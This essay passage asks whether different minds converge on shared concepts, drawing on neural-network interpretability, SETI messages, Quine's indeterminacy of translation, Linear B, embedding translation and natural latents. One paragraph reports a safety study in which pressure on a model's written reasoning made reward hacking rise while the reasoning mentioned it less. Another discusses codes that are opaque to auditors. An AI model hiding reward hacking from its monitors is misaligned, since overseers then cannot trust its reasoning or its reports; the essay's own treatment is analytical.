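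Several families of grids can solve the task, however, and which ones a network learned varied with its random starting weights. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished strong universality, in which every network learns the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which networks share principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. They found evidence only for the weak form. Networks consistently started with the simplest family, which records only whether a shuffle is odd or even. After that, simplicity was a poor predictor of what they learned. They often learned larger grids when smaller ones would have sufficed, and of two families of the same size, they more often learned the one that performs worse for a given total size of weights.

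Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. Suppose you shuffle five cards twice and want to know whether the top card has ended up at the bottom. You need to know where the first shuffle put it, say third, and whether the second shuffle moves the third card to the bottom. A typical unit in these networks gave each of the five places a different number, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It took the number for the card's place after the first shuffle and subtracted the number for the place whose card the second shuffle moves to the bottom. The result was zero exactly when the places matched. There are 25 such questions, one for each card and final position, and the answers together identify the combined shuffle. Mathematicians call a set such as "all shuffles that send the top card to the bottom" a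 coset.

Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied grids, except in the trivial odd-or-even case. They also showed that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well, because the two procedures give closely related scores. To decide between the two, they changed how the networks' units handle negative totals. A standard unit replaces a negative total with zero, so it misses mismatches that come out negative. When each unit dropped the minus sign instead, the networks' error shrank further, which makes sense if the units are checking for a match but is hard to explain if they are multiplying grids.

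Two teams had complete access to networks of the same design and tested their explanations, but still described different procedures. A SETI researcher would have less evidence, because they would see only the aliens' answers.

### Variants of one procedure

Since 2025, researchers have argued that much of this variety is superficial. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the networks' methods to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose the answer to a sum is a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the answer must be 10, the only number on both lists.

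This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A 59-hour clock can't be split up like that, since 59 is prime, but a network can use less exact information. Each of its circles narrows the answer down to a stretch of neighbouring positions. Because the circles order the numbers differently, a few of these stretches together are enough to single out one number. McCracken and colleagues regard clocks and pizzas as two ways of carrying out this plan. They calculated that the number of circles a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and the counts in trained networks matched this. On a 66-hour clock, where some exact divisions are available, the networks used those more than others. The researchers suspect that a version of the plan covers every operation of this general type, including shuffles, but they did not test the cases between clocks and shuffles.

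In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues. At the stage where the two were supposed to differ, the clock network's numbers formed the same filled disc as the pizza network's. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, the researchers concluded that the clock procedure is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. A network of a third design, which receives its two inputs side by side, formed a doughnut-shaped surface instead, though the disc is a flattened version of that surface. The finding covers only modular addition.

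*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for expecting circles. Once a network has learned that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, the argument goes, its encodings of the numbers should fall along a closed loop. This is close to Minsky's reasoning, because the rules of the task allow very few shapes.

A shared procedure can be hard to recognise, however. Earlier researchers applied the tools that had worked for addition to networks trained on modular multiplication, and saw no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds one by putting the numbers in a different order. On a 7-hour clock, multiplying by 3 repeatedly gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, then 1 again. Number those positions from 0 to 5, and 2 is in position 2 while 6 is in position 3. The positions add to 5, and the number in position 5 is 5. This is correct,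 since 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 more than 7. In this order, multiplying numbers means adding their positions round a circle. Researchers needed the right notation to see the pattern, much as Swartz feared with alien physics.

Some of the variety is real. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified two-layer network trained on the complete table, every unit settles on a single family of grids. When order doesn't matter, as in addition, each unit settles on the family that was strongest in it at the random start. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem which families training selects in networks in general.

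More training does not lead to the simplest version either. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained three networks on arithmetic on a 53-hour clock. All three learned to use rotations, but different ones. One circle would have been enough, yet every network used several, and the number rose towards the maximum of 26 with further training. The cause was weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small by penalising their squares. If one circle supplies a full score of 1, the penalty is 1² = 1, but if two circles supply half each, it is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The penalty is therefore lowest when the network uses every available circle, although a person would call that solution the most complicated.

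### Function, procedure and concept

Neural networks can't show that an alien would come to add, because people chose the task and trained the networks until they got the sums right. The main support for the claim that other minds will arrive at addition is still Minsky's reasoning and his study of a few thousand Turing machines. These make it likely that other minds would count and plausible that they would use ordinary whole-number arithmetic, but they give much less reason to expect any particular piece of more advanced mathematics.

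Whether two minds use the same procedure depends on how much detail one compares. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations of a network are equivalent if all their possible implementations are. The addition networks seem to share a general method of combining several vague clues until one answer is left, though they differ in which circles supply the clues. But they also have the same sort of units and training, which may explain the shared method better than anything about addition does. Sparseness may well lead similar machines to similar procedures, but these networks did not find the one a schoolchild would use to add on a 59-hour clock, which is to add in the ordinary way and subtract 59 if the total is too big, even though that is about as simple as a procedure gets.

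The case for a shared concept is weaker still. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clock arithmetic, shuffles and the symmetries of polygons, then looked for ideas that mathematicians consider basic. They found some evidence that networks had learned that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. When they left one number out of training altogether, networks still gave the same answer to both versions of a sum more often than chance, although the answers were often wrong. Probes were also usually better at detecting when both inputs came from a mathematically natural subset, such as the even numbers on a 100-hour clock, than when both came from a random subset of the same size, but in some runs they did little better than guessing.

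Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that their networks had learned the concept of zero. Someone who understands zero can add it to a symbol they have never seen and know that the answer is that symbol. None of the networks could do this reliably. The test is hard for a network that has not been trained on the new symbol, and Kvinge and colleagues accept that their methods may have missed the concept. The concept may also have been of little use to the networks, since only 199 of the 10,000 sums on a 100-hour clock involve zero, and a network can learn those the same way as the others. An alien who replied correctly to Hogben's 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 would have shown that it can add, but we would still have to find out whether it treats zero as a number.

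## Reading a signal without a shared language

Hogben's opening signal was a single sum. In 1960 the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published a course of lessons in a language he called Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*. The lessons begin much as Hogben's signal did and go on to time, conversation and the motion of bodies. Freudenthal hoped that a reader who knew no human language could learn Lincos from the broadcast alone.

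### Messages written for strangers

Lincos teaches its first terms by example because it can't define them in words. The reader receives five pulses, an unfamiliar signal and three pulses, then seven pulses, the same signal and two pulses, then many more pairs in which the larger number always comes first. The reader should then recognise the signal as "is greater than". "Less than", "equals" and "plus" follow in the same way, and binary numerals later replace the pulses. To teach the second as a unit of time, Lincos pairs a long tone with the number of seconds it lasts, so the reader can measure the tone and work out the length of a second.

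Conversation is harder to teach by example. Freudenthal invented two characters, Ha and Hb, who set each other problems. In one scene Ha asks which number gives 10 when multiplied by 4. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha replies *Mal*. Hb then answers 5/2, and Ha replies *Ben*. The two answers are equal, so *Mal* can't mean "false". Freudenthal meant it to mean "bad", and Ha says it because Hb hadn't simplified the fraction. A reader who took *Mal* to mean "not in lowest terms" could explain this scene equally well, and would discover the mistake only in a scene without fractions.

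In November 1974, the Arecibo radio telescope sent a picture towards a star cluster. Hutson (2023) explains in *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* that the telescope sent 1,679 binary digits by switching between two frequencies, one for each digit value. Because 1,679 is the product of two primes, 23 and 73, the digits fit only two rectangles, apart from a single long line. They look like a jumble when arranged 73 wide and 23 tall, but show a person, the double helix of DNA, the solar system and the telescope when arranged 23 wide and 73 tall. If the message had been one digit longer, the reader would have had 38 rectangles to try.

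Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, look for the layout without relying on prime numbers. According to Hutson, their program tries every possible arrangement and scores how orderly each one looks. It scores small patches by counting how many of a vast stock of tiny computer programs would produce them, and the whole by measuring how far an image compressor can shrink it. When the team enlarged the Arecibo picture sixfold, to a width of 138, the score rose most sharply at that width. With the original picture, the correct width still stood out after a quarter of the digits had been flipped. But the method works only if the message has some order to detect, and a message compressed thoroughly to save energy would not look orderly in any layout.

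A receiver who finds the layout may still not understand the picture. Hutson asks whether a shape in such a picture would be an alien body, a spacecraft, an equation or a smudge. Even when the sender and receiver are both human scientists, the receiver can get stuck before reaching that question. Drake mailed a similar puzzle of 551 digits to scientists who had attended the 1961 Green Bank meeting, and reportedly only the engineer Bernard Oliver solved it.

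| What the reader has to do | Lincos | Arecibo message |
|---|---|---|
| Sense the parts | Separate pulses from pauses and keep them in order | Tell two frequencies apart and count every digit |
| Recognise the form | See that the transmission is a series of examples | Arrange the digits in a grid |
| Get from form to meaning | Generalise from the examples as a human would | Match an outline to the thing it resembles |
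| Bring to the task | Counting, and later some idea of two parties talking | Some chemistry, and the idea that the signal's own wavelength is the unit for the person's height |

*A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) objects that a society of blind aliens could get nothing from a visual message. That seems too strong, since blind people read raised diagrams by touch. But the Arecibo picture does need a reader who makes or uses pictures of some kind, and a technological species might well do without them. Lincos avoids pictures but depends more on how the reader generalises.

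### Signals written for nobody

Lincos and the Arecibo message were designed to help recipients understand them. In *That Alien Message*, a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, scientists receive a signal that at first comes with no lessons. Stars begin to flicker, one per second, each becoming either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. At the 16,385th flicker the pattern starts to roughly repeat, which suggests a grid with rows of 512 cells and 32 digits in each cell. The scientists propose theories of what the grid depicts, and test them by showing clever students only the first 32 rows and seeing how well the students' models predict the other 224. Two theories survive. Ten years later a second grid arrives, which fits small movements in one theory's five-dimensional space and rules out the other theory. From a handful of such grids, the scientists work out much of the physics of another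 universe.

The moral of Yudkowsky's story is that people use evidence very poorly. One binary digit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, and the first grid alone contains more than four million digits. The arithmetic is right, but no amount of data can separate two theories that predict the same flickers. The meaning of a word comes up only at the end of the story, when creatures on the grid arrange their tentacles into signs and try to teach humanity the word for "rock", in a lesson like those in Lincos.

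A network's activations are closer to the early grids, since nothing in ordinary training rewards the network for making them readable to people. Many language models also produce something much more like a message, the reasoning they write out in ordinary words before they answer. This reasoning is far easier to read than activations, but it can change if training rewards or penalises its content. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which such pressure made a model's reasoning use 61 per cent fewer terms associated with reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the test). In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, those terms stayed about as common. But in the run with pressure on the reasoning, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the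 share of hacks that its reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

### Quine's rabbit

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that translation could have no right answer even when a reader has all possible evidence. In *Word and Object*, published the same year as Lincos, Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language has no known relatives. A rabbit runs past, someone says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But "gavagai" could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is.

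Pointing doesn't settle the matter, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist could point to the ear and then to the foot and ask whether this is the same gavagai. A "yes" would favour "rabbit" only if the linguist has correctly translated the local word for "same". If that word means "belongs to the same animal as", "yes" fits "rabbit part" equally well. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers would say in any circumstances and still contradict each other. There would then be no fact about which manual was right. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. It goes further than the problem with Linear A, which is only a shortage of evidence.

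Lincos has the same weakness. Suppose a reader takes the numerals to stand for debts, so that 3 means minus three. The sign that Freudenthal meant as "greater than" must then mean "less than", because minus five is less than minus three. Addition needs no change. Ordinary multiplication fails, because minus two times minus three is plus six, while this reader takes 6 to mean minus six. The reader can fix this by taking the multiplication sign to mean "multiply, then reverse the sign". Every lesson in whole-number arithmetic is then true under this reading, so the reader won't discover the difference from more lessons of that kind.

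How much this matters depends on what the translation is for. If a concept is a rule for sorting situations, then "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" sort them the same way, since both apply whenever a rabbit is there. A linguist who picks the wrong one will never be surprised. *Mal* is more worrying, because "bad" and "not in lowest terms" agree in one scene and differ in another. Similarly, an animal classifier's "dog" category might match ours on every training photograph and differ on the next one. Unlike Quine's, these differences lead people to wrong predictions, but they are less deep because more evidence can expose them.

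### Whether an untranslatable language would look like one

Donald Davidson accepted much of Quine's picture but drew a more hopeful lesson. He imagined an interpreter who had only a person's behaviour to go on. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued against the idea that other minds might have concepts so different from ours that we could never translate them. To call a set of noises a language, we have to suppose that some of its sentences are true. Davidson argued that we don't understand what "true" means for sentences we can't translate even in principle, so we could have no grounds for calling the noises a language.

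Davidson considered a possible way around his argument. We might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even though we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were really translating Plutonian.

Davidson gave a different answer for partial failures of translation. An interpreter has to begin by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, because otherwise their words could mean anything. Once the interpreter has used that assumption to make sense of most of what they say, a few odd sentences will be left over. He thought the evidence could not show whether these express strange concepts, or ordinary concepts combined with strange beliefs.

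The philosopher Thomas Nagel made what seems to me a decisive objection to the stronger half of this argument.

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not understand Maxwell's equations, yet one of them could argue, as Davidson does, that their language could express everything. We know that this argument would be wrong, and we could be making the same mistake relative to minds that understand more than we do. But Davidson's reasoning does describe the evidence available to a SETI researcher, who would have trouble telling an untranslatable message from an elaborate natural signal.

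Researchers can find good evidence of a concept in a neural network without first translating it, which is harder to do with an alien signal. If they alter part of an activation and the answers change, they have shown that this part affects the answers, even if no one can say what it represents.

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. A doctoral student writing for Oxford's Department of Computer Science takes this to mean that meaning comes from shared forms of life. Just before the remark, Wittgenstein mentions travellers who have mastered the language of a strange country and still can't make sense of its people. The lion is a surprising example because lions, like us, get hungry, sleep, fight and raise young, whereas an alien might do none of these things.

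The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that we would understand a talking lion but learn little from it about ordinary lions, because the ability to talk would have made its mind so different from theirs. The argument applies fairly well to language models. People understand what the models write, but the training that made the models fluent does not guarantee that their sentences describe the activations that produced them.

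### Linear B

Philosophers' examples are invented, but people have deciphered real scripts with no bilingual text and without knowing at first which language they were reading. The best case is Linear B, which Arthur Evans found on clay tablets at Knossos in Crete in 1900. Nobody could read it for half a century.

The first real progress came from structure alone. In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober noticed groups of words that began with the same signs but ended differently, which suggested that the language changed its word endings as Latin does. Suppose someone wrote the Latin *dominus*, *domini* and *domino* in a script with one sign per syllable. The third sign would stand for *nu*, *ni* and *no* in turn, three different signs with the same consonant. Kober could infer this way which signs shared a consonant without knowing what the consonant was. The English architect Michael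 Ventris extended this into a grid, where signs in the same row shared a consonant and signs in the same column shared a vowel.

The grid had no sounds in it until 1952. Ventris guessed that certain words found only on the Cretan tablets were the names of Cretan towns, and tried Amnisos, spelled *a-mi-ni-so*, and Knossos, spelled *ko-no-so*. Each guess also gave partial sounds to other signs, because if one sign is *ni*, every sign in its row begins with *n* and every sign in its column ends in *i*. The resulting words were an early form of Greek, which Ventris had not expected. The strongest check came from a tablet not used in the decipherment. It showed three-legged cauldrons beside the word *ti-ri-po-de*, and vessels with four, three and no handles beside words that described them correctly.

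Ventris and Kober shared a great deal with the scribes who wrote the Linear B tablets. They knew that human languages are made of consonants and vowels and that many change their word endings. They could recognise drawings of chariots and jars and see that the tablets were lists with totals. A later script from Cyprus had a few similar signs whose sounds scholars knew. Towns named on the tablets had kept their names. Above all, the language turned out to be Greek, which people had never stopped speaking.

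Linear A suggests how much it helped that Linear B turned out to be written in Greek. Both scripts were used on Crete and they share many signs, so scholars can assign approximate sounds to much of Linear A. They still can't read it, partly because fewer and shorter texts survive, but also because the sounds don't match any language they know. We shouldn't expect an alien message to match a known language either.

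### Translating without a dictionary

Kober's method used the relations among signs within one script. A similar idea lets a computer translate between the text embeddings of different AI models. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often 768 of them, that a model produces to summarise a passage. A model gives similar lists to passages with similar meanings. The usual measure of this similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When two unrelated models embed the same sentence, the cosine similarity between their lists may be about 0, so comparing the lists directly doesn't show that they represent the same sentence.

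Learning to convert one model's embeddings into another's is easy with paired examples, meaning the same sentences embedded by both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did it without paired examples in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They gave their program, vec2vec, a million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by another. Their work was inspired by the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable.

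The program converts each embedding into a shared intermediate form and then into the other model's format. Training adjusts it to keep a total penalty low:

*L* = *L*(adversarial) + λ × [λ₁*L*(reconstruction) + λ₂*L*(cycle) + λ₃*L*(geometry)]

The λs set how much each part counts. In the adversarial part, additional networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that they misclassify. The reconstruction part penalises changes to an embedding when it is converted to the shared form and back to its original format. The cycle part penalises changes after a round trip through the other model's format. The geometry part penalises the translator if two passages that were close together end up far apart.

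The geometry part deals with something very like Quine's problem. A translator could swap all the passages about cookery with passages about football. The translated collection could still look genuine, and translating it back would recover every original passage. But cookery lies near nutrition and football lies near rugby, so the swap would change the distances between passages. When Jha and colleagues removed the geometry part in one test, the correct passage ranked about 4,197th out of 8,192 on average, no better than guessing. Removing the cycle part was nearly as damaging.

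Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec on every pairing of five text models. Three of the five were built on the same earlier model, and their embeddings were already similar enough to match almost perfectly without vec2vec, so the real test was the 14 translations between unrelated models. In those, the translated embedding had an average similarity of 0.74 to 0.87 to the correct one, and the correct passage ranked first out of 8,192 between 82 and 100 per cent of the time. Another program could also recover something about the content of up to 80 per cent of a set of company emails from their translated embeddings.

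Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on questions and Wikipedia passages. It coped well with tweets, but on medical records the success rate between unrelated models ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. With CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, the rate ranged from about zero to 72 per cent. Training was also unreliable. In one comparison, 14 of 15 attempts succeeded for a related pair of models, but only 3 of 15 did for an unrelated pair. A reader with no paired examples would need some way to tell which 3 had succeeded.

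*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) offers a simpler method that avoids much of this. It sorts each model's embeddings into clusters, which should correspond to recurring topics, and measures how similar each cluster is to the others from the same model. It then looks for the pairing of clusters across the two models that makes these similarities agree best, much as someone could match two unlabelled maps of the same country by the distances between towns. It uses the pairs to calculate a rotation that turns one set of embeddings into the other, then refines that rotation. Dar repeats the matching 30 times and keeps the result with the best agreement, which can be calculated without any paired texts. The method runs on an ordinary processor and needs about 60,000 passages instead of two million.

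A rotation is nearly enough to align the maps, which suggests that these models arrange passages in much the same way. On the project's website, Jha and colleagues go further, saying that all encoders learn nearly the same representations, "regardless of architecture or training data". Their own results for CLIP and medical records don't support that. All the models learned from human text, and both methods assume that the two collections of passages cover roughly the same subjects in roughly the same proportions. That assumption would fail if one collection were all about cookery and the other all about football.

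The result partly eases Quine's worry that a huge number of translations might fit equally well. Even with no shared examples, the pattern of similarities in these experiments was irregular enough to pick out one translation, which was nearly always right. A symmetrical pattern would not have been enough, just as you can't tell the corners of an equilateral triangle apart by the distances between them. The order of the whole numbers is symmetrical in this way, which is why a reader of Lincos could read them all as debts.

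But vec2vec matches passages with other passages, not with things in the world such as rabbits. If one model's embeddings were about rabbits and the other's about undetached rabbit parts, the distances could be identical and the translation would score perfectly. Unlike Quine's linguist, Jha and colleagues also had a correct answer to check against, because they could embed the same passage with both models. They found that relations among texts can mostly replace a dictionary when the two models were trained on similar texts. Kukla's selection problem, the difficulty of hitting on the same topic, hardly arises, because both models cover all their topics at once.

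### Whales

John Morris, one of the four researchers behind vec2vec, suggested in his essay *All AI Models Might Be The Same* (2025) that the approach might one day help people read Linear A and understand whales. The obvious candidates are sperm whales, which exchange short bursts of clicks called codas. In principle, researchers could train one model on recordings of codas and another on human language, then look for a translation between their embeddings.

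One difficulty is the small amount of data. In a large study, Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues (2024) analysed 8,719 sperm whale codas, or bursts of clicks. When Jha and colleagues gave vec2vec only 10,000 embeddings from one of two text models, it ranked the correct passage first about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent when they gave it 50,000. Each embedding also summarised a passage of several dozen words, which probably contains far more information than one coda.

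More recordings would help with that, but translation would still depend on the assumption that both sides talk about the same things. Whales presumably have a lot to communicate about depth, squid and one another, and nothing about most topics on Wikipedia. A translator that always finds the best available match would still produce a translation, and it might read fluently.

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues (2023) tackled this case in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*. They assume that the translator can tell plausible translations from implausible ones, but not that the two sides discuss related subjects or have similar grammar. For two simplified models of language, they prove that errors become rarer as the language becomes more complex and as the two sides have more common ground. The first part is encouraging, since a more complex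 system of whale calls would be easier to translate. The second part returns us to the question of how much common ground there is.

Whale researchers have evidence that vec2vec doesn't use. They can record which whale called, where it was and what it did next, and they can play calls back and watch the response. They are in roughly the position of Quine's linguist, who can at least see the rabbit that prompts the speaker's word.

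### Rules that change as the message goes on

Everything so far assumes that a signal keeps the same meaning throughout a message. Kober could compare word endings only because each sign kept its sound from one tablet to the next. The 2026 proposal from Oxford's Department of Computer Science drops this assumption. It describes "self-modifying communication," in which each message also changes the rules for reading the next one.

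In the proposal's example, a sender transmits "I like like", and the repeated word signals that the receiver should predict the rest of the sentence. The receiver works out what the sender meant and updates a model that the two share, so the prediction may be different the next time a word is repeated. The two could have a coherent conversation that sounded like noise to anyone else.

A toy code shows the appeal and the danger of making a symbol's meaning depend on what came before it. Suppose a sender wants to transmit 3, 1, 4, and adds the previous number to each one, keeping only the last digit. The signal is 3, 4, 5. The receiver reads 3, subtracts it from 4 to get 1, and subtracts that from 5 to get 4. A transmitted 4 means 1 if the previous original number was 3, but 2 if it was 2, so counting how often each digit appears would mislead an eavesdropper. But if noise turns the first 3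 into a 5, the receiver gets 5, 9, 6, and every number after the error is wrong too. The proposal acknowledges that such fragility would be a serious drawback across interstellar distances. It also notes that when AI agents develop their own signals in simulations, they tend to settle on stable conventions.

The toy code is still easy to break because its rules change according to a fixed rule. Anyone who guesses that rule and has the whole transcript can read everything. A code is much harder to break when the changes depend on something outside the transcript. According to the proposal, creatures with direct access to each other's internal states, perhaps through chemical signals, might develop such a code, and recordings of their messages would lack information an outsider needed to read them.

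The proposal suggests a possible parallel with AI systems that remember past conversations and adapt to the people they talk to, though it doesn't claim that any current system communicates this way. An auditor could misread such a system's words by assuming they kept the same meaning throughout a long relationship. Researchers with full access could study the system's side of the exchange by saving its memory at each step and replaying the conversation, but they couldn't copy the other half of the shared model, which would be in the user's head.

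## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the conditions for translating concepts

Jha and colleagues could translate between text models because the models arranged passages in similar ways, and Ventris could read Linear B because its language was Greek. Nobody could have been sure of either fact beforehand. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), has tried to work out when a translation between two minds' concepts is certain to exist.

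The work began with the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds in the same environment will settle on roughly the same concepts. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a gear. A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Similarly, in a box of bouncing balls, tiny uncertainties about the balls' positions grow with every collision until nobody can predict where any ball will be, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone far away could use only those three numbers.

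Wentworth's post divides the hypothesis into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The first claim is the easiest to believe, and an early simulation gave it some support. Wentworth generated random networks of variables that influence their neighbours and compared two distant regions of 110 variables each. The information connecting the regions had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. The simulation could not test the second claim, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

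The second claim is plausible for some words and doubtful for others. One commenter on Wentworth's post contrasted "tree" with "justice". Our concept of a tree probably depends mostly on trees, but our concept of justice may depend as much on the social instincts we happened to evolve. An alien might never discover those instincts by studying the physical world.

Another commenter described a case that challenges the third claim. Traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by picturing an island off to one side of their route and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although the navigators sometimes use one that doesn't exist. The navigators had great difficulty understanding what a Western map showed. Both groups had human brains and wanted to cross the same ocean, but they used different tools and ended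 up with different concepts. The anthropologists eventually worked out what the island was for, so the case counts against shared concepts more than against translation.

Wentworth's hypothesis allows a mind to lack some natural concepts. People on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow, and an alien who observes Earth but cares about nothing on its surface will probably have no concept of trees. On this view, a mind's needs affect which concepts it picks up but not which ones are available. Wentworth also expects the available concepts to be discrete, so a mind may have our concept of a tree or lack it but won't have one that is almost the same. The evidence for this is that people can learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among endless slightly different meanings. But people also have similar brains, which could explain their fast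 learning equally well.

### The theorem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved a narrower result, which gives the exact conditions under which one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the detailed states of two separate chunks of gas in the same container. Each model explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity the agent does not observe directly. Alice's latent is *A* and Bob's is *B*.

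The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, meaning that they give every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂ the same probability. It also uses two conditions on latents. The first is mediation. A latent Λ mediates if it accounts for everything that connects the two observations, so that they are independent once we know its value:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

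The second is redundancy. A latent is redundant if each observation alone is enough to work it out, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of the gas is an approximate example. We can determine it from either chunk, and once we know it, observing the molecules' motions in one chunk doesn't help us predict their motions in the other.

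Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and that both their latents mediate. The theorem then has two directions:

- If *A* is a natural latent, *A* is a function of *B*, whichever mediating latent Bob uses.
- If *A* is a function of *B* for every mediating latent Bob could use, *A* is a natural latent.

To prove the first direction, we fix the value of Bob's latent, *B*. Because *B* mediates, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent. Alice's latent, *A*, is natural, so we can work it out from either *X*₁ or *X*₂, and the two answers always agree. Two dice thrown independently can agree every time only if every face of both dice has the same number. Likewise, *A* can have only one value once *B* is fixed, so *A* is a function of *B*.

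For the second direction, suppose Bob uses *X*₁ itself as the latent. This mediates trivially, because once *X*₁ is known, it has no remaining uncertainty that could be correlated with *X*₂. If Alice's guarantee covers this version of Bob, *A* must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could equally have chosen *X*₂, so *A* must also be a function of *X*₂, which completes the redundancy condition.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob tracks every molecule in both chunks, we can calculate Alice's latent, the temperature, from his, but we can't calculate his from hers. Translation works in both directions only if both latents are natural, in which case they carry the same information. The one-way guarantee is the useful one for finding human concepts inside a network, with the human as Alice and the network as Bob.

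The guarantee also doesn't cover how hard the translation would be. If Bob stored the temperature in encrypted form, it would still be a function of Bob's latent, even if no computer could break the code in the lifetime of the universe. Three researchers who reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023, and wrote out formal proofs of its early theorems, objected that information theory measures how much a variable reveals regardless of how it is encoded. Wentworth agreed. The 2025 theorem still has this gap, so it can show that a translation exists without giving us any reason to think we could find it.

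### A coin and a noisy copy

Real observations seldom determine a latent exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version that allows for errors, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty before anyone sees the result. If Bob's latent *B* falls short of mediation by ε₁ bits, and each observation leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent *A*, then knowing *B* leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about *A*.

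Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times (*X*₁), then another 1,000 times (*X*₂). The median of each batch is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The bias mediates perfectly, since the flips are independent once we know it. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same median. On average, seeing only the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

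A rough calculation shows where that number comes from. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias lies in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. That happens about 6 per cent of the time, and the uncertainty is then about one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. So if Bob thinks in terms of the coin's bias, and Alice only in terms of "mostly heads" and "mostly tails", Alice's concept can be recovered almost entirely from Bob's.

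The median isn't a natural latent, however, because it doesn't mediate between batches. A batch with 600 heads and one with 900 have the same median but lead to very different expectations about the next batch. Two batches share nearly four bits of information, and the median can carry at most one. The example therefore illustrates only the first half of the argument, that any full explanation of what connects two observations must contain whatever both reveal.

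It is easy to construct a case where translation fails. Suppose Alice's latent is the result of a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1. The two observations are copies of that result, and noise independently flips each copy with probability 1/4. The toss mediates, because nothing else connects the copies. But if a copy reads 1, the toss was 1 with probability only 3/4, which leaves

−¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits

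of uncertainty out of the original one. The toss is far from redundant, so Alice has no guarantee.

The lazy version of Bob ignores the toss and uses the first copy as his latent, predicting that the second copy will match it five times in eight. Alice's model gives the same figure, since the copies match when both are right (9/16) or both are wrong (1/16). No record of copies, however long, could favour one model over the other. Yet knowing Bob's latent leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. The two copies share only about 0.05 bits of information, so a model with no latent comes closer to meeting the conditions than Alice's does.

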